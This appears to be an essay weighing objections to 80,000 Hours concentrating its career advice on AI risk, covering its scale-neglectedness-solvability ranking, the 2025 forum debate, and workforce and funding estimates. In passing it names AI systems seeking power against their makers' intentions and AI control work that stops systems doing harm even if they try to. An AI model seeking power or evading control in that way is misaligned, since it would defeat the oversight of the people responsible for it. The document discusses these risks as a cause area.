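# Objections to concentrating effective altruist career advice on AI risk

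## What the career advice says and what is disputed

Members of the effective altruism movement try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then give money or work accordingly. They spend much of their effort comparing cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare, biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens) or the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The movement's best-known career adviser is 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It has about 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. It offers articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, mostly to English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45.

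Since 2025, the organisation has put nearly all its new effort into AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) says it focuses on the "existential-scale issues" that advanced AI may create, meaning those that could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future. Its examples are AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions, extreme concentration of power among a few people, and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build. "AI risk work" here means the technical, policy and supporting jobs meant to prevent such harms.

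80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* ranks loss of control of AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, but calls the three nearly tied. After them come great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

### How the ranking works

The ranking rests on a three-part test that Coefficient Giving, a large funder in the movement, first devised. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out a version with numbers. Scale is how much better the world would become if people solved the problem. Solvability, which other writers call tractability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of present effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money or labour the problem already gets. Written as ratios, the three multiply into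 the quantity an altruist wants to know:

good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

The last factor is neglectedness. One newcomer enlarges a field of 100 people by 1%, and a field of 100,000 people by 0.001%. Because the factors vary so widely between causes, 80,000 Hours scores each one on a logarithmic scale and adds up the points. Two extra points represent ten times as much good. Its staff are reasonably confident in a difference of four points (a hundredfold) and treat three or fewer as a close call.

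80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion, and its 2026 guide puts philanthropic spending against factory farming at about $400 million. In proportional terms, an extra dollar therefore adds about 750 times as much to the work against factory farming as to global health, which is worth nearly six points. For solvability, 80,000 Hours reports that some charities can save a child's life for $3,000, and that one campaign against caged egg production cost about $85 million over ten years and spared around a billion hens a life in cages. That is 8.5 cents a hen, or roughly 35,000 hens for the $3,000 that could save a child. Which cause ranks higher then depends on how much a hen's suffering counts, which spending figures can't settle. Someone who gives animals no moral weight will put global health first regardless of the other two factors.

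The hen figure is also weak because it averages over a decade of past spending. A new donor needs the marginal value, which is the good that one more dollar or person does given what others already do. *Thinking at the Margin* uses the standard example that water is worth more to humanity than diamonds, yet one more gallon of water is worth very little to someone with a working tap. Marginal value usually falls as a field grows because people take the best opportunities first, which economists call diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns within a cause are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of effort produces about the same progress. Under that assumption, the ten-thousandth person in a field adds a tenth of what the thousandth did.

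When outcomes are uncertain, the test uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Expected value*, a 10% chance of saving 100 people and a 20% chance of saving 50 both have an expected value of ten lives. The case for focusing on AI risk relies heavily on the same arithmetic. 80,000 Hours calculates that a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of an event that would kill everyone is worth 80 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

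80,000 Hours uses these tools to argue for work on AI risk. On scale, it expects AI systems that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks to exist by 2040, perhaps much sooner, and thinks such systems could lead to extinction. On neglectedness, it counts a few thousand people working on the risks, compared with millions working on conventional social issues. On solvability, it points out that governments and companies are still forming the laws and norms that will govern AI, so people can influence them now.

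80,000 Hours has published differing estimates of the advantage of working on AI risk. An older summary, *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, records scores from 2016 that made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world. The current guide gives a lower figure, rating work on AI risks as "plausibly another 100 times more impactful" than work on one of the best global health programmes, which it rates at about 100 times typical work on social issues in the United States. Together, these estimates imply that work on AI risks has 10,000 times the impact of typical US social work on such issues. Yet 80,000 Hours' problem list page puts the advantage of the most pressing problems over causes such as education in rich countries at between 100 and 1,000 times, and the framework article warns that its own scores can suggest implausible gaps of 10,000 times.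 The comparisons are not quite like for like, but a discrepancy of ten times or more suggests that the ranking is largely a matter of judgement and that critics can reasonably question how reliable the numbers are.

Personal fit is how well someone would do in a role compared with the others who might do it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* treats it as a multiplier on the job's average impact, and advises readers never to take a high-impact job they would be bad at. Fit differs from comparative advantage, which depends on what each member of a group would give up elsewhere.

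### Three claims in one dispute

People who argue about this advice often conflate three claims: that AI risk is the most pressing problem, that an advisory organisation should therefore spend its effort on it, and that nearly every altruistic person should work on it. A person can accept the first and reject the other two.

80,000 Hours uses "most pressing" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean the problem where an additional person can do the most good given how society already allocates its effort. A problem becomes less pressing in this sense as more people work on it, and the organisation concedes that its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice. Suppose an additional person now does 100 times as much good in AI risk as in global health, and the field of AI alignment and control grows from the roughly 1,000 people 80,000 Hours now counts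 to 10,000 while global health stays as it is. With logarithmic returns, the advantage would shrink to tenfold. AI risk would still come first, but many other considerations could outweigh the smaller advantage.

What an advisory organisation should do also depends on what its staff know, which readers trust it, and who else would serve the readers it stops serving. 80,000 Hours admits that its effort does not match its ranking of problems exactly, since a small team gains from learning a few problems well and can help with some problems better than with others. When it announced its 2025 decision, it wrote that some readers might disagree because of their views on AI, and others because they preferred an adviser that covered many causes, "irrespective of their views about AI". A commenter on the forum where the announcement appeared objected on the second ground and doubted the decision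 "even from within an AGI-focused lens" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can). Conversely, someone who ranks pandemics first could still be glad that one organisation specialises in AI careers, provided that another covers biosecurity.

80,000 Hours denies the claim about nearly everyone. It says that even if its whole audience agreed with its views, not all of them should work on its top problems. It gives three reasons: people differ in fit and in the openings they find, returns diminish as a field fills, and a few people exploring a new area can teach the group whether it is promising enough for others to follow. It does hope that most people who engage with its advice will aim to work on one of the problems on its main list, which includes farmed animals and global health as well as AI.

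Personal fit can change which option scores highest in the framework. Somebody who could lead the field gets four points, a reasonable match gets two, and somebody without motivation or relevant skills gets none. Suppose an economist with ten years in malaria policy accepts that AI risk is a hundred times more pressing than global health, which gives AI a four-point lead. If she scores four on fit for malaria and zero for AI, the two options tie. If the AI field then grows tenfold, its lead drops to two points and malaria scores higher. But if she would be a reasonable match for AI policy, she gains two points there, and AI scores higher at the field's current size. 80,000 Hours adds that people tend to overlook how many kinds of work a single problem needs, which should make scores of zero rarer than newcomers think. It also acknowledges that the gaps between top performers and typical ones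 reflect luck as well as skill. That is a reason to lower the high scores, since nobody can choose a career based on future luck.

The adviser does not say that everyone should work on AI, so critics who attack that claim are not disputing its stated position. They may still have a valid objection to its practice. The organisation no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, and it said in 2025 that its job board would set a higher standard for other roles. Readers who find current research on only one cause could mostly end up working on AI anyway. Whether they do is a factual question that the adviser's disclaimer does not settle.

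### Three groups of objections

Some objections hold that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may be far off, may never come, or may prove less dangerous than forecasters fear. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) calls the focus on AI "a significant bet" that could prove wrong if progress plateaus, the risks are lower, or other problems matter more. The case for focusing on AI is also partly moral. 80,000 Hours lists its concern for all future generations and its tolerance for work with very uncertain results among the assumptions that drive its ranking. Without those assumptions, and without the view that AGI may come soon and change everything, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. Someone who also denied that animals matter might put global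 health first.

The ranking depends on some of these assumptions more than others. 80,000 Hours argues that a person who cares only about humans now alive, but expects transformative AGI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI and biological risks at the top, because those risks threaten people alive today. If that is right, rejecting the concern for future generations is not enough to reject the ranking. The beliefs about how soon such AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be matter more, and events can test them.

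Evidence against this part of the premise would include a lasting stall in AI capabilities or investment, or years in which powerful systems spread without the predicted harms. A forum commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to a broader focus if investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours has committed to changing course if it stops believing that AI is the most pressing problem, but its May 2026 strategy sets no such threshold. Moral assumptions need a different kind of check. The model in *Causes and uncertainty*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the movement, lets users enter their own ranges for the uncertain quantities and see how the comparison between causes changes. This can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not which of them are true.

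The worry that AI risk work could itself do harm is harder to classify. People who raise it accept that the danger is serious but question whether a given job reduces it. The worry matters more if the danger is greater, so evidence of rapid AI progress doesn't answer it. Only evidence about the effects of particular grants, research and jobs would help.

Other critics accept the premise but object to how the community allocates people. They argue that thousands of careers may rest on one shared mistake, that the community loses colleagues who would notice it, and that other fields lose people they need. 80,000 Hours advises people to be nearly neutral about risk only when they are small actors within their cause and their results are not correlated with everyone else's. A single graduate can easily meet the first condition, but a movement whose members have all followed the same forecast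 meets neither. 80,000 Hours also accepts that a large group working together should most likely spread out over several areas, so the disagreement is about how widely to spread and whether the present spread is about right.

The useful evidence in this dispute concerns how many people work in each field, whether employers in animal welfare or biosecurity lose candidates they would otherwise have hired, how much the latest recruits to AI risk work add, and whether effective altruists reached their views independently or took them from the same few sources. Forecasts of AI progress do little to settle it. A more serious risk from AI justifies a larger share of people working on it, but that share need not be nearly everyone.

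The remaining objections concern an individual's choice of career. A graduate may be badly suited to the available jobs, may feel pushed towards them by friends and mentors, or may find several moral views plausible but have only one career in which to act on them. These objections don't depend on doubts about AI. They also don't show that the community has sent too many people into the field, since a field can be the right size and still be a poor choice for a particular person.

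People can gather evidence about their own fit, often within weeks, which is unusual in this dispute. 80,000 Hours recommends testing fit with a few hours of reading, then conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only after that an internship or a degree. It also suggests applying for many jobs, since employers have seen more people succeed and fail than any applicant has, though their judgement is far from perfect. In the review of hiring research that 80,000 Hours cites, structured interviews predicted later performance best, with a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for work samples and 0.07 for years of experience. One rejection from an AI safety organisation is therefore weak evidence of poor fit, but rejections from several employers are much stronger evidence.

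## The 2025 decision by 80,000 Hours and the charge of neglecting other causes

The charge that 80,000 Hours neglects other causes predates the 2025 decision by several years. A forum user complained that the main advice article on the organisation's home page amounted to recruiting people for AI safety. The user said the article dismissed climate change and nuclear war as not neglected enough, and gave global poverty and animal welfare one sentence, as areas for people who do not focus on long-term effects. The user thought this ignored how changes in values and the indirect effects of helping people now can also affect the distant future.

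A staff member answered that only two of the nine priority career paths then on the site were directly about AI safety. They also said the podcast had begun recording an episode with Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supported AI safety work but thought the classic arguments for it needed more scrutiny. The 80,000 Hours Podcast (2020) released that episode in July, so the complaint dates from mid-2020 at the latest.

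Part of the user's criticism is now outdated. The user doubted that advanced AI would arrive within several decades and called deep learning a set of brittle tricks, which few people would say now. The rest has become harder to answer. The 2026 site menu of 80,000 Hours lists nine AI-focused career paths and eight others. It may not use the same categories as the earlier list, but staff could no longer give the old answer of two in nine.

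### The announcement and the people who objected

Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced the decision on 20 March 2025. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so the decision changed how its staff would spend their time. The chief executive gave three reasons: AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of the staff would not have predicted five years earlier; governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for it; and 80,000 Hours could help more people act in the meantime. The organisation would cut back its research and job listings outside AI but keep its old articles and episodes online, perhaps with less promotion. It also said explicitly that not everyone should work on AI.

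In the discussion underneath, staff said that about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI, and that 80,000 Hours expected the share to rise to roughly 80% over the next two years. On the job board, the higher bar would mostly affect listings in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Listings in pandemic preparedness and nuclear security would stay, because staff thought both fields mattered in a world that might soon have AGI.

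The two most popular critical comments that followed, from users called Rockwell and zdgroff, received 185 and 158 votes, against 228 for Bowerman's announcement itself. Many forum readers clearly took the objections seriously, but the votes don't measure how much of the community agreed, let alone how much of 80,000 Hours' much larger readership, because people choose whether to comment on such a post. People who had drifted away from the movement or never heard of it were unlikely to be there, so the thread is useful for its arguments but a poor measure of wider opinion.

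The leading critics were not sceptics about AI, either. Rockwell found the new direction valuable and even exciting, and Zdgroff worked on AI full-time. There was some dispute about the forecasts. One commenter pointed out that an AI system could satisfy the AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, without being able to replace human workers, and 80,000 Hours conceded that the question was a mediocre proxy. But most of the criticism would stand even if AGI arrived by 2030, because it concerned what a trusted general adviser should do in that situation.

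### The lost entry point

Rockwell worried mainly that smaller projects could not quickly replace the careers site 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building. The site covered many causes, ranked well in search engines and had people's trust. Newcomers with a general wish to do good could use it to learn to compare problems and find work on one of them, whether or not they accepted the site's view of AI.

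Neglecting other causes matters even to somebody who cares only about AI risk. One commenter in the thread on 80,000 Hours' decision had found effective altruism while looking for ways to do good through his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. He later gave the largest share of his donations for the year to AI work and managed the French translation of the career guide. Zdgroff cited a community survey in which about 30% of respondents said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their favourite cause, which for most of them was not existential risk.

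There is good evidence that 80,000 Hours was an important entry point to effective altruism. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important for their getting involved, a higher share than for anything else. The survey cannot show how many of them would have been put off by an AI-focused site. It also leaves out everyone who looked at the site and left.

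University groups had a more practical problem, which was whether to keep referring members to 80,000 Hours. An organiser at the University of Chicago said that the group ended its introductory course by asking members to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours, but would probably stop doing so. The organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting the service as good for all kinds of careers when its advisers leaned towards AI. Another user said that sending people there would now feel like a bait and switch. Someone replied that the phrase better described the old arrangement, in which an adviser with firm views had only seemed open-minded.

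That reply seems right, and staff made a similar one, saying that their website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was and that they wanted to be honest about it. Honesty justifies changing the home page, but it is a weaker reason to end research on other causes, since an organization can put AI at the top of every page and still employ someone to keep up with factory farming.

One staff member called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though worth it overall, and others hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency. The video figures give that hope some support. Koehler reports in *80 000 hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* that one of the organisation's films about AI had more than 10 million views and another more than 3 million. Visits to the website, meanwhile, fell in the second half of 2025. 80,000 Hours attributes this to a cut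 in marketing, which is plausible because an internal analysis had already found that its advertisements were attracting promising users at a higher cost than it wanted. The fall in visits is therefore not evidence that the AI focus drove readers away. The film audiences don't show that the new approach makes up for the old one either, because a view is half an hour of someone's time, and what matters here is whether people go on to change their careers.

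One-to-one advice was a smaller part of the loss than readers of the thread might think, because most newcomers had always used the general service through the articles and the podcast. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. It has since become more selective, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%, and has begun approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

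### Could someone else fill the gap?

One commenter objected to the decision on the grounds that at least one organisation should give career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. Another replied that there should also be at least one excellent organisation for AI careers, that it needs to exist now, and that only 80,000 Hours could provide it quickly. If both arguments are sound, the remaining practical question is which job someone else could take over sooner.

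Many people in the thread wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its general service and put its AI work under a separate brand. Harnes, a forum user, asked whether this might protect the trust that the general service had earned, especially if AI progress levelled off and the bet on AI looked foolish. Staff had considered a second website, but replied that building an audience for it would take time they did not think they had. They also said that an organisation which claims to tell people the most important facts about their careers should put those facts on its main site.

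The first half of that reply looks weaker now than it did in March 2025, because 80,000 Hours has since built a large audience for AI under a new name within weeks. In July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a separate YouTube channel about AI. The channel's first long film had over three million views within a month, and the channel soon had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's main channel. A careers website is harder to launch, though, because it depends more on search rankings and on recommendations from people who have used it.

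Staff also pointed to other advisers, namely Probably Good, which covers many causes but leans towards global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which covers animals. One commenter, who had been reluctant to recommend Probably Good, looked again and found its site much improved. Another noted that career advice, unlike a community's main forum, is not a natural monopoly, so people who want a general adviser can fund one.

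The smaller groups also help a meaningful number of people. High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced workers, estimates that it supported more than 50 career transitions in 2025. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. The two groups count different things and both are reporting on themselves, but the gap is smaller than their difference in fame would suggest. However, a service for experienced professionals does little for a second-year student, and a service for animal advocates assumes that its users have already chosen to work on animal welfare. The University of Chicago group needed advice for people who had not yet chosen a cause. Of the alternatives raised in the thread, Probably Good most clearly fits that need, so a lot depends on how fast it can grow.

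This is also why the complaint about consultation has some force. A young forum user who had moved from clinical medicine into biosecurity because of coaching from 80,000 Hours objected that the change came with no warning. Notice would have given Probably Good time to prepare and let student groups revise courses built on 80,000 Hours' material. Another user doubted that notice would have done more than soften the shock, and thought an independent organisation should do what it believes is best.

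80,000 Hours could have warned the organisations it expected to take over part of its work, even though it did not owe anyone a vote. A member of its staff said in the thread, as reassurance, that it had been talking about the change for more than a year. That was long enough to give a warning, which need not have delayed anything. Bowerman published the plan after the decision was made, partly so that others could respond to it, and apologised to one critic for the hurt it had caused.

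### Limited capacity and the causes that remain in scope

The staff's basic defence was that they had too few researchers to cover AI properly, and wanted to do that first. The organisation grew from the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024 to 50 staff by early 2026, six of them on the web team. In May 2026, Koehler still described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks. An organisation that wants to grow as fast as it can will always be short of people, so the shortage cannot by itself explain why none of them should write about anything else.

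One writer for other causes would be a sixth of that web team, or 2% of the whole staff. Someone who believes that the next hour spent on AI does a hundred times as much good as an hour spent on other causes will think even 2% is too much. But someone who puts the advantage at ten times might well disagree, since AI already has several writers and the other causes have none. The capacity argument therefore depends on the ranking of causes and on how quickly returns diminish within 80,000 Hours. The staff did not apply the argument strictly, since the podcast team's plan left about a fifth of its episodes for other subjects.

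The charge of neglect is least convincing for the job board. 80,000 Hours wrote in the announcement that listing non-AI jobs takes little away from finding AI jobs, whereas writing a non-AI article means not writing one about AI. The staff member who runs the board explained that searching for new roles and judging borderline ones took the most effort. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, the board would rely more on outside evaluators. 80,000 Hours later acknowledged that it might overlook less established organisations as a result. This probably affects new charities most, because they have few other ways to reach applicants.

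Rockwell had argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs its nuclear and biosecurity experts working at their best now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, mostly agreed. He said that staff choose projects by how much they would help AI go well, not by how closely they relate to AI. By that test, much work on pandemics qualifies. The organisation's later work partly supports his account, since it updated its main article on catastrophic pandemics in May 2026 and still recommends careers in nuclear security. But the announcement also invited somebody else to start an advisory service for biosecurity and nuclear careers unrelated to AI, so the decision covers only part of what Rockwell wanted.

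Global health fails the test however cheaply it saves lives. Fenwick told another commenter that halving malaria deaths within a year would be worth doing for its own sake but would not noticeably improve the odds that AGI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. He was explaining why malaria work now falls outside what 80,000 Hours studies, not claiming that AI makes it pointless. A malaria researcher has lost a source of new advice, but the announcement gives them no particular reason to change jobs. One sympathetic commenter said that people already doing valuable work elsewhere were never the organisation's main audience.

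A commenter also pointed out that most of the individuals AGI will affect are animals, and asked whether 80,000 Hours had taken this into account. Staff replied that its definition of impact includes non-human beings and would continue to. A second critic feared that AI under firm human control could let people farm animals on a far larger scale, which might be worse than losing control of AI. Fenwick sympathised and said the new strategy covered the risk of harmful values becoming permanent.

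These answers treat animals as beings that AI might affect, which does not help a reader who wants to work on cages and slaughterhouses this year. As zdgroff reminded the staff, their own article calls factory farming possibly humanity's greatest current moral mistake. 80,000 Hours still lists factory farming among its core problems, and its old material remains useful, but will become less so as campaigns, laws and employers change, unless someone revises it.

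### Results and the promised signs for changing course

80,000 Hours judged early on that the change had gone well. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it said that staff energy and excitement had increased and that teams had changed their priorities. It also warned that the review was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about briefly. Staff morale is also weak evidence about the effect on users.

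Later figures mainly concern results within AI. In *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis wrote in August 2026 that the headhunting team, which finds candidates for organisations working on transformative AI, had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In the latest quarter it had run 187 searches for 79 organisations. Roughly half the people hired for the jobs it searched for had never been in its database of over 16,000 candidates. That could mean 80,000 Hours needs to recruit more from outside its usual circles, as its staff hoped to do with the new strategy, or that it would benefit from the wider audience its critics wanted to keep.

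Among 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the job board made up about a fifth of the top candidates, and the median employer still rated the board 8 out of 10. But 80,000 Hours reports that the number of weaker applicants had risen since 2024. These figures don't settle the charge of neglect. To judge it, one would want placements by cause before and after March 2025, and some idea of where people went for advice instead. 80,000 Hours promises an update every six months in its *Organisational reviews*, but the latest one listed in September 2026 covered the second half of 2025.

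In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. untanglerfish had asked for a public threshold, and the strategy of May 2026 has none. Later events show why a threshold would be useful but hard to choose. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recounts recording a video for 80,000 Hours about why many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already swinging back. An organisation that based its strategy on expert opinion might have begun to reverse course just as the evidence turned. A threshold based on investment or on what AI systems can do would have been steadier.

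Any threshold also needs a date, and 80,000 Hours has used several. The forum announcement said AGI was plausible by 2030. One version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) says "within the next decade", or by about 2035. The 2026 strategy says "likely by 2040", and 80,000 Hours explains in a note that it chose a conservative date to avoid constantly revising the document. That is a sensible reason, but if AGI has not arrived by 2031, critics and staff could disagree about whether the forecast behind the decision has failed.

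## Two workers and two causes: comparative advantage and marginal value

The strongest defence of 80,000 Hours' decision is that AI is urgent in a way other causes are not. The stakes are high, few people work on the risks, and there may be little time to make a difference. Governments and charities already employ millions of people in health, education and poverty relief, so a graduate who passes over global health leaves a small gap. They can also return to that field in ten years, when it may be too late to prevent an AI catastrophe.

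Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, makes a version of this argument in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. But Coefficient Giving is also significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare this year.

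Some people go further and argue that AI makes other work worth less. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a forum discussion, one commenter pointed out that malaria nets look much worse if everyone dies in a few years. Another replied that this holds only at the extremes, and that improving people's lives keeps its value if the next few decades fall somewhere in between. If the chance of an extreme outcome is 30%, health work loses roughly 30% of its expected value, a small loss compared with the hundredfold advantages in 80,000 Hours' rankings. Most of the urgency argument therefore depends on the stakes and on how few people work on AI.

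### Ana and Ben

Even if AI is the most urgent cause, someone still has to decide who should work on it. Suppose Ana and Ben can each work in AI or in health, and would produce the following units of good per year in each. The units already account for how much each cause matters.

| | In AI | In health | Gain from choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If each field has one place, putting Ana in AI and Ben in health produces 12 units, while swapping them produces 14. Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, but she is only slightly more useful in AI than in health, whereas Ben is three times as useful in AI as in health. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage in AI.

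Without coordination, they would probably end up with 12. Each does more good in AI, so both apply for the AI job, and the employer hires Ana because she is the better candidate. Neither can then improve the result alone, because each could only move into the job the other holds. Consistent with this result, 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* recommends following comparative advantage when people coordinate closely to fill a limited number of positions, as effective altruists do, and otherwise taking whichever job does the most good at the margin.

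Coordination requires knowing who else is available, and applicants seldom know this. A software engineer commenting on *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* suggested that individuals watch the signals from the job market instead. The commenter had had little success with engineering jobs in the movement but had won small prizes for writing, and wondered whether this was because effective altruism already had plenty of strong engineers.

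If neither worker reduces what the other can achieve in AI, both should work there, for a total of 16. But if the second person to enter produces half as much as they otherwise would, because the first has taken the best project, both working in AI gives at most 13 (10 from Ana and 3 from Ben), and splitting them is again better, at 14. Concentration produces more only if the second worker keeps more than two-thirds of their usual output, so comparative advantage supports it only while returns in AI don't fall too much as people enter.

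In this version, Ana can find the right answer by herself if she counts what she adds to a field's output, not what she produces. If Ben is already in AI, her arrival raises the field's output from 6 to 13. She adds 7, which is less than the 8 she would add in health. But she would produce 10 herself, and that is the number she would notice, since nobody sees the work Ben would have done without her.

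The example leaves out the people who would take the jobs that Ana and Ben turn down. Suppose a third candidate, who would otherwise do nothing comparable, could produce 7 units in the health job. Ana now adds only 1 by taking it, and both she and Ben should work in AI. The urgency argument is right about this for causes that the world already staffs. But the same reasoning applies to AI employers. An employer with an excellent second choice loses little when Ana goes elsewhere, so how much she adds there depends heavily on the number and quality of the applicants it rejects.

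The example also depends on the two causes being close in value. If AI work were worth twice as much as the table assumes and each field had one place, Ana in AI and Ben in health would produce 22, while the reverse would produce 20. If AI had room for both, they would produce 26 there, even with Ben's output halved by crowding. *Comparative advantage in the talent market*, a forum post, argues that effective altruists should put personal fit first even if it leads them to a cause they don't consider a top priority. That is good advice when two causes are close in value at the margin. If one is a hundred times as valuable, fit will rarely outweigh the difference, except for people who would be almost useless in the leading field.

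### What diminishing returns imply for a whole group

An advantage of a hundred times need not last, because it shrinks as people respond to it. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns within a cause are roughly logarithmic. Let n be the number of people in a field and w its weight, meaning how much good a given proportional increase in effort does there. The field's total value is then

value = w × ln(n)

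and one more person adds w × ln((n + 1)/n), which for any sizeable field is very nearly

marginal value = w / n

Doubling the field therefore halves the value of the next entrant. A group is best distributed when nobody could add more by moving, which means w/n is the same in every field. Headcounts should then be proportional to weights, so a field with nine times the weight of another should have nine times as many people.

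This doesn't necessarily rule out sending every effective altruist into AI, because n includes everyone in a field, and most of them have never heard of effective altruism. Suppose AI risk and global health had equal weight, with 1,100 people working on the first and a million on the second. A newcomer would add about 900 times as much in AI. If 10,000 effective altruists all went into AI, the last of them would still add about 90 times as much there as in health. Diminishing returns are therefore a poor reason for a small movement to send people into a very large field, unless those people have found a neglected part of it.

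Diminishing returns are a much better reason to enter small fields. In a field with 50 people and a tenth of AI's weight, a newcomer adds 2.2 times as much as in AI, but the advantage disappears once the field reaches 110 people. It would be worth moving about 60 people, which hardly affects the overall allocation. But ten such fields would take 600, more than half as many as now work on AI risk by the usual count.

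### How crowded the field is

That count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Of those 1,100, 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. If the weight stayed the same and returns are logarithmic, someone entering in 2025 added a little over a third as much as someone entering in 2022.

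McAleese found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, objected that this measures the number of people at AI safety organisations, not the number working on AI safety. It leaves out academics who do relevant research under another name, and many Chinese groups. The reader estimated that the centre had 18 technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected that McAleese had credited it with 25 people, when perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. McAleese accepted that the figure was a proxy. The first reader expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, which seems likely given how much AI research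 takes place in universities.

Comparing the totals probably overstates the growth since 2022. McAleese counted 100 non-technical workers in 2022. The 2025 table lists about 290 people at non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022, so either those groups nearly tripled their staff in three years or the new list includes some groups that the old one missed. McAleese's fitted growth rates, based on founding dates going back to 2010, are about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. At those rates the field would have reached nearly 1,400 people by autumn 2026.

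No full recount seems to exist for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The estimate is too rough to show whether the number is rising.

The answer also depends on where one draws a field's boundaries. McAleese's table assigns about 120 people to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and 11 to AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. If the two had equal weight, a newcomer would add eleven times as much in control. The real gap is smaller, because McAleese gave each organisation a single category and put all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. Still, somebody who hears only that "AI safety" has 1,100 people could miss large differences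 within it, and joining the most crowded part of a neglected field may add less than the field's average suggests.

Money has grown much faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main funders, as of 1 November:

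| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | about 32 | about 138 |
| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

By these totals, funding more than tripled in a year, which is probably an overestimate. Some grants appear twice because funders give to one another, Astralis did give money before 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without that foundation, the totals still nearly triple.

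Whether this makes the field less neglected depends on whether one is offering money or labour. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, sketches a model of how the two combine in a footnote to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). If one adds logarithmic returns to his simplest version, a field with K dollars and L workers has the value

value = w × [a × ln(K) + (1 − a) × ln(L)]

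where a is the share of the work that depends on money. An extra worker then adds w × (1 − a)/L, and K has dropped out. Tripling the funding cuts the value of another dollar by two-thirds but leaves the value of another worker unchanged. MacAskill thinks that money replaces labour less easily than this formula assumes, in which case more funding makes each extra worker more valuable.

So the new money is a reason to donate elsewhere, but not by itself a reason to work elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's statement that there are more promising projects than people to work on them supports this. But its grants also pay for higher salaries, and if these attract enough people, the value of an additional worker will fall. Headcounts would show the increase only after some delay, so a student who begins training now should expect to enter a more crowded field than today's.

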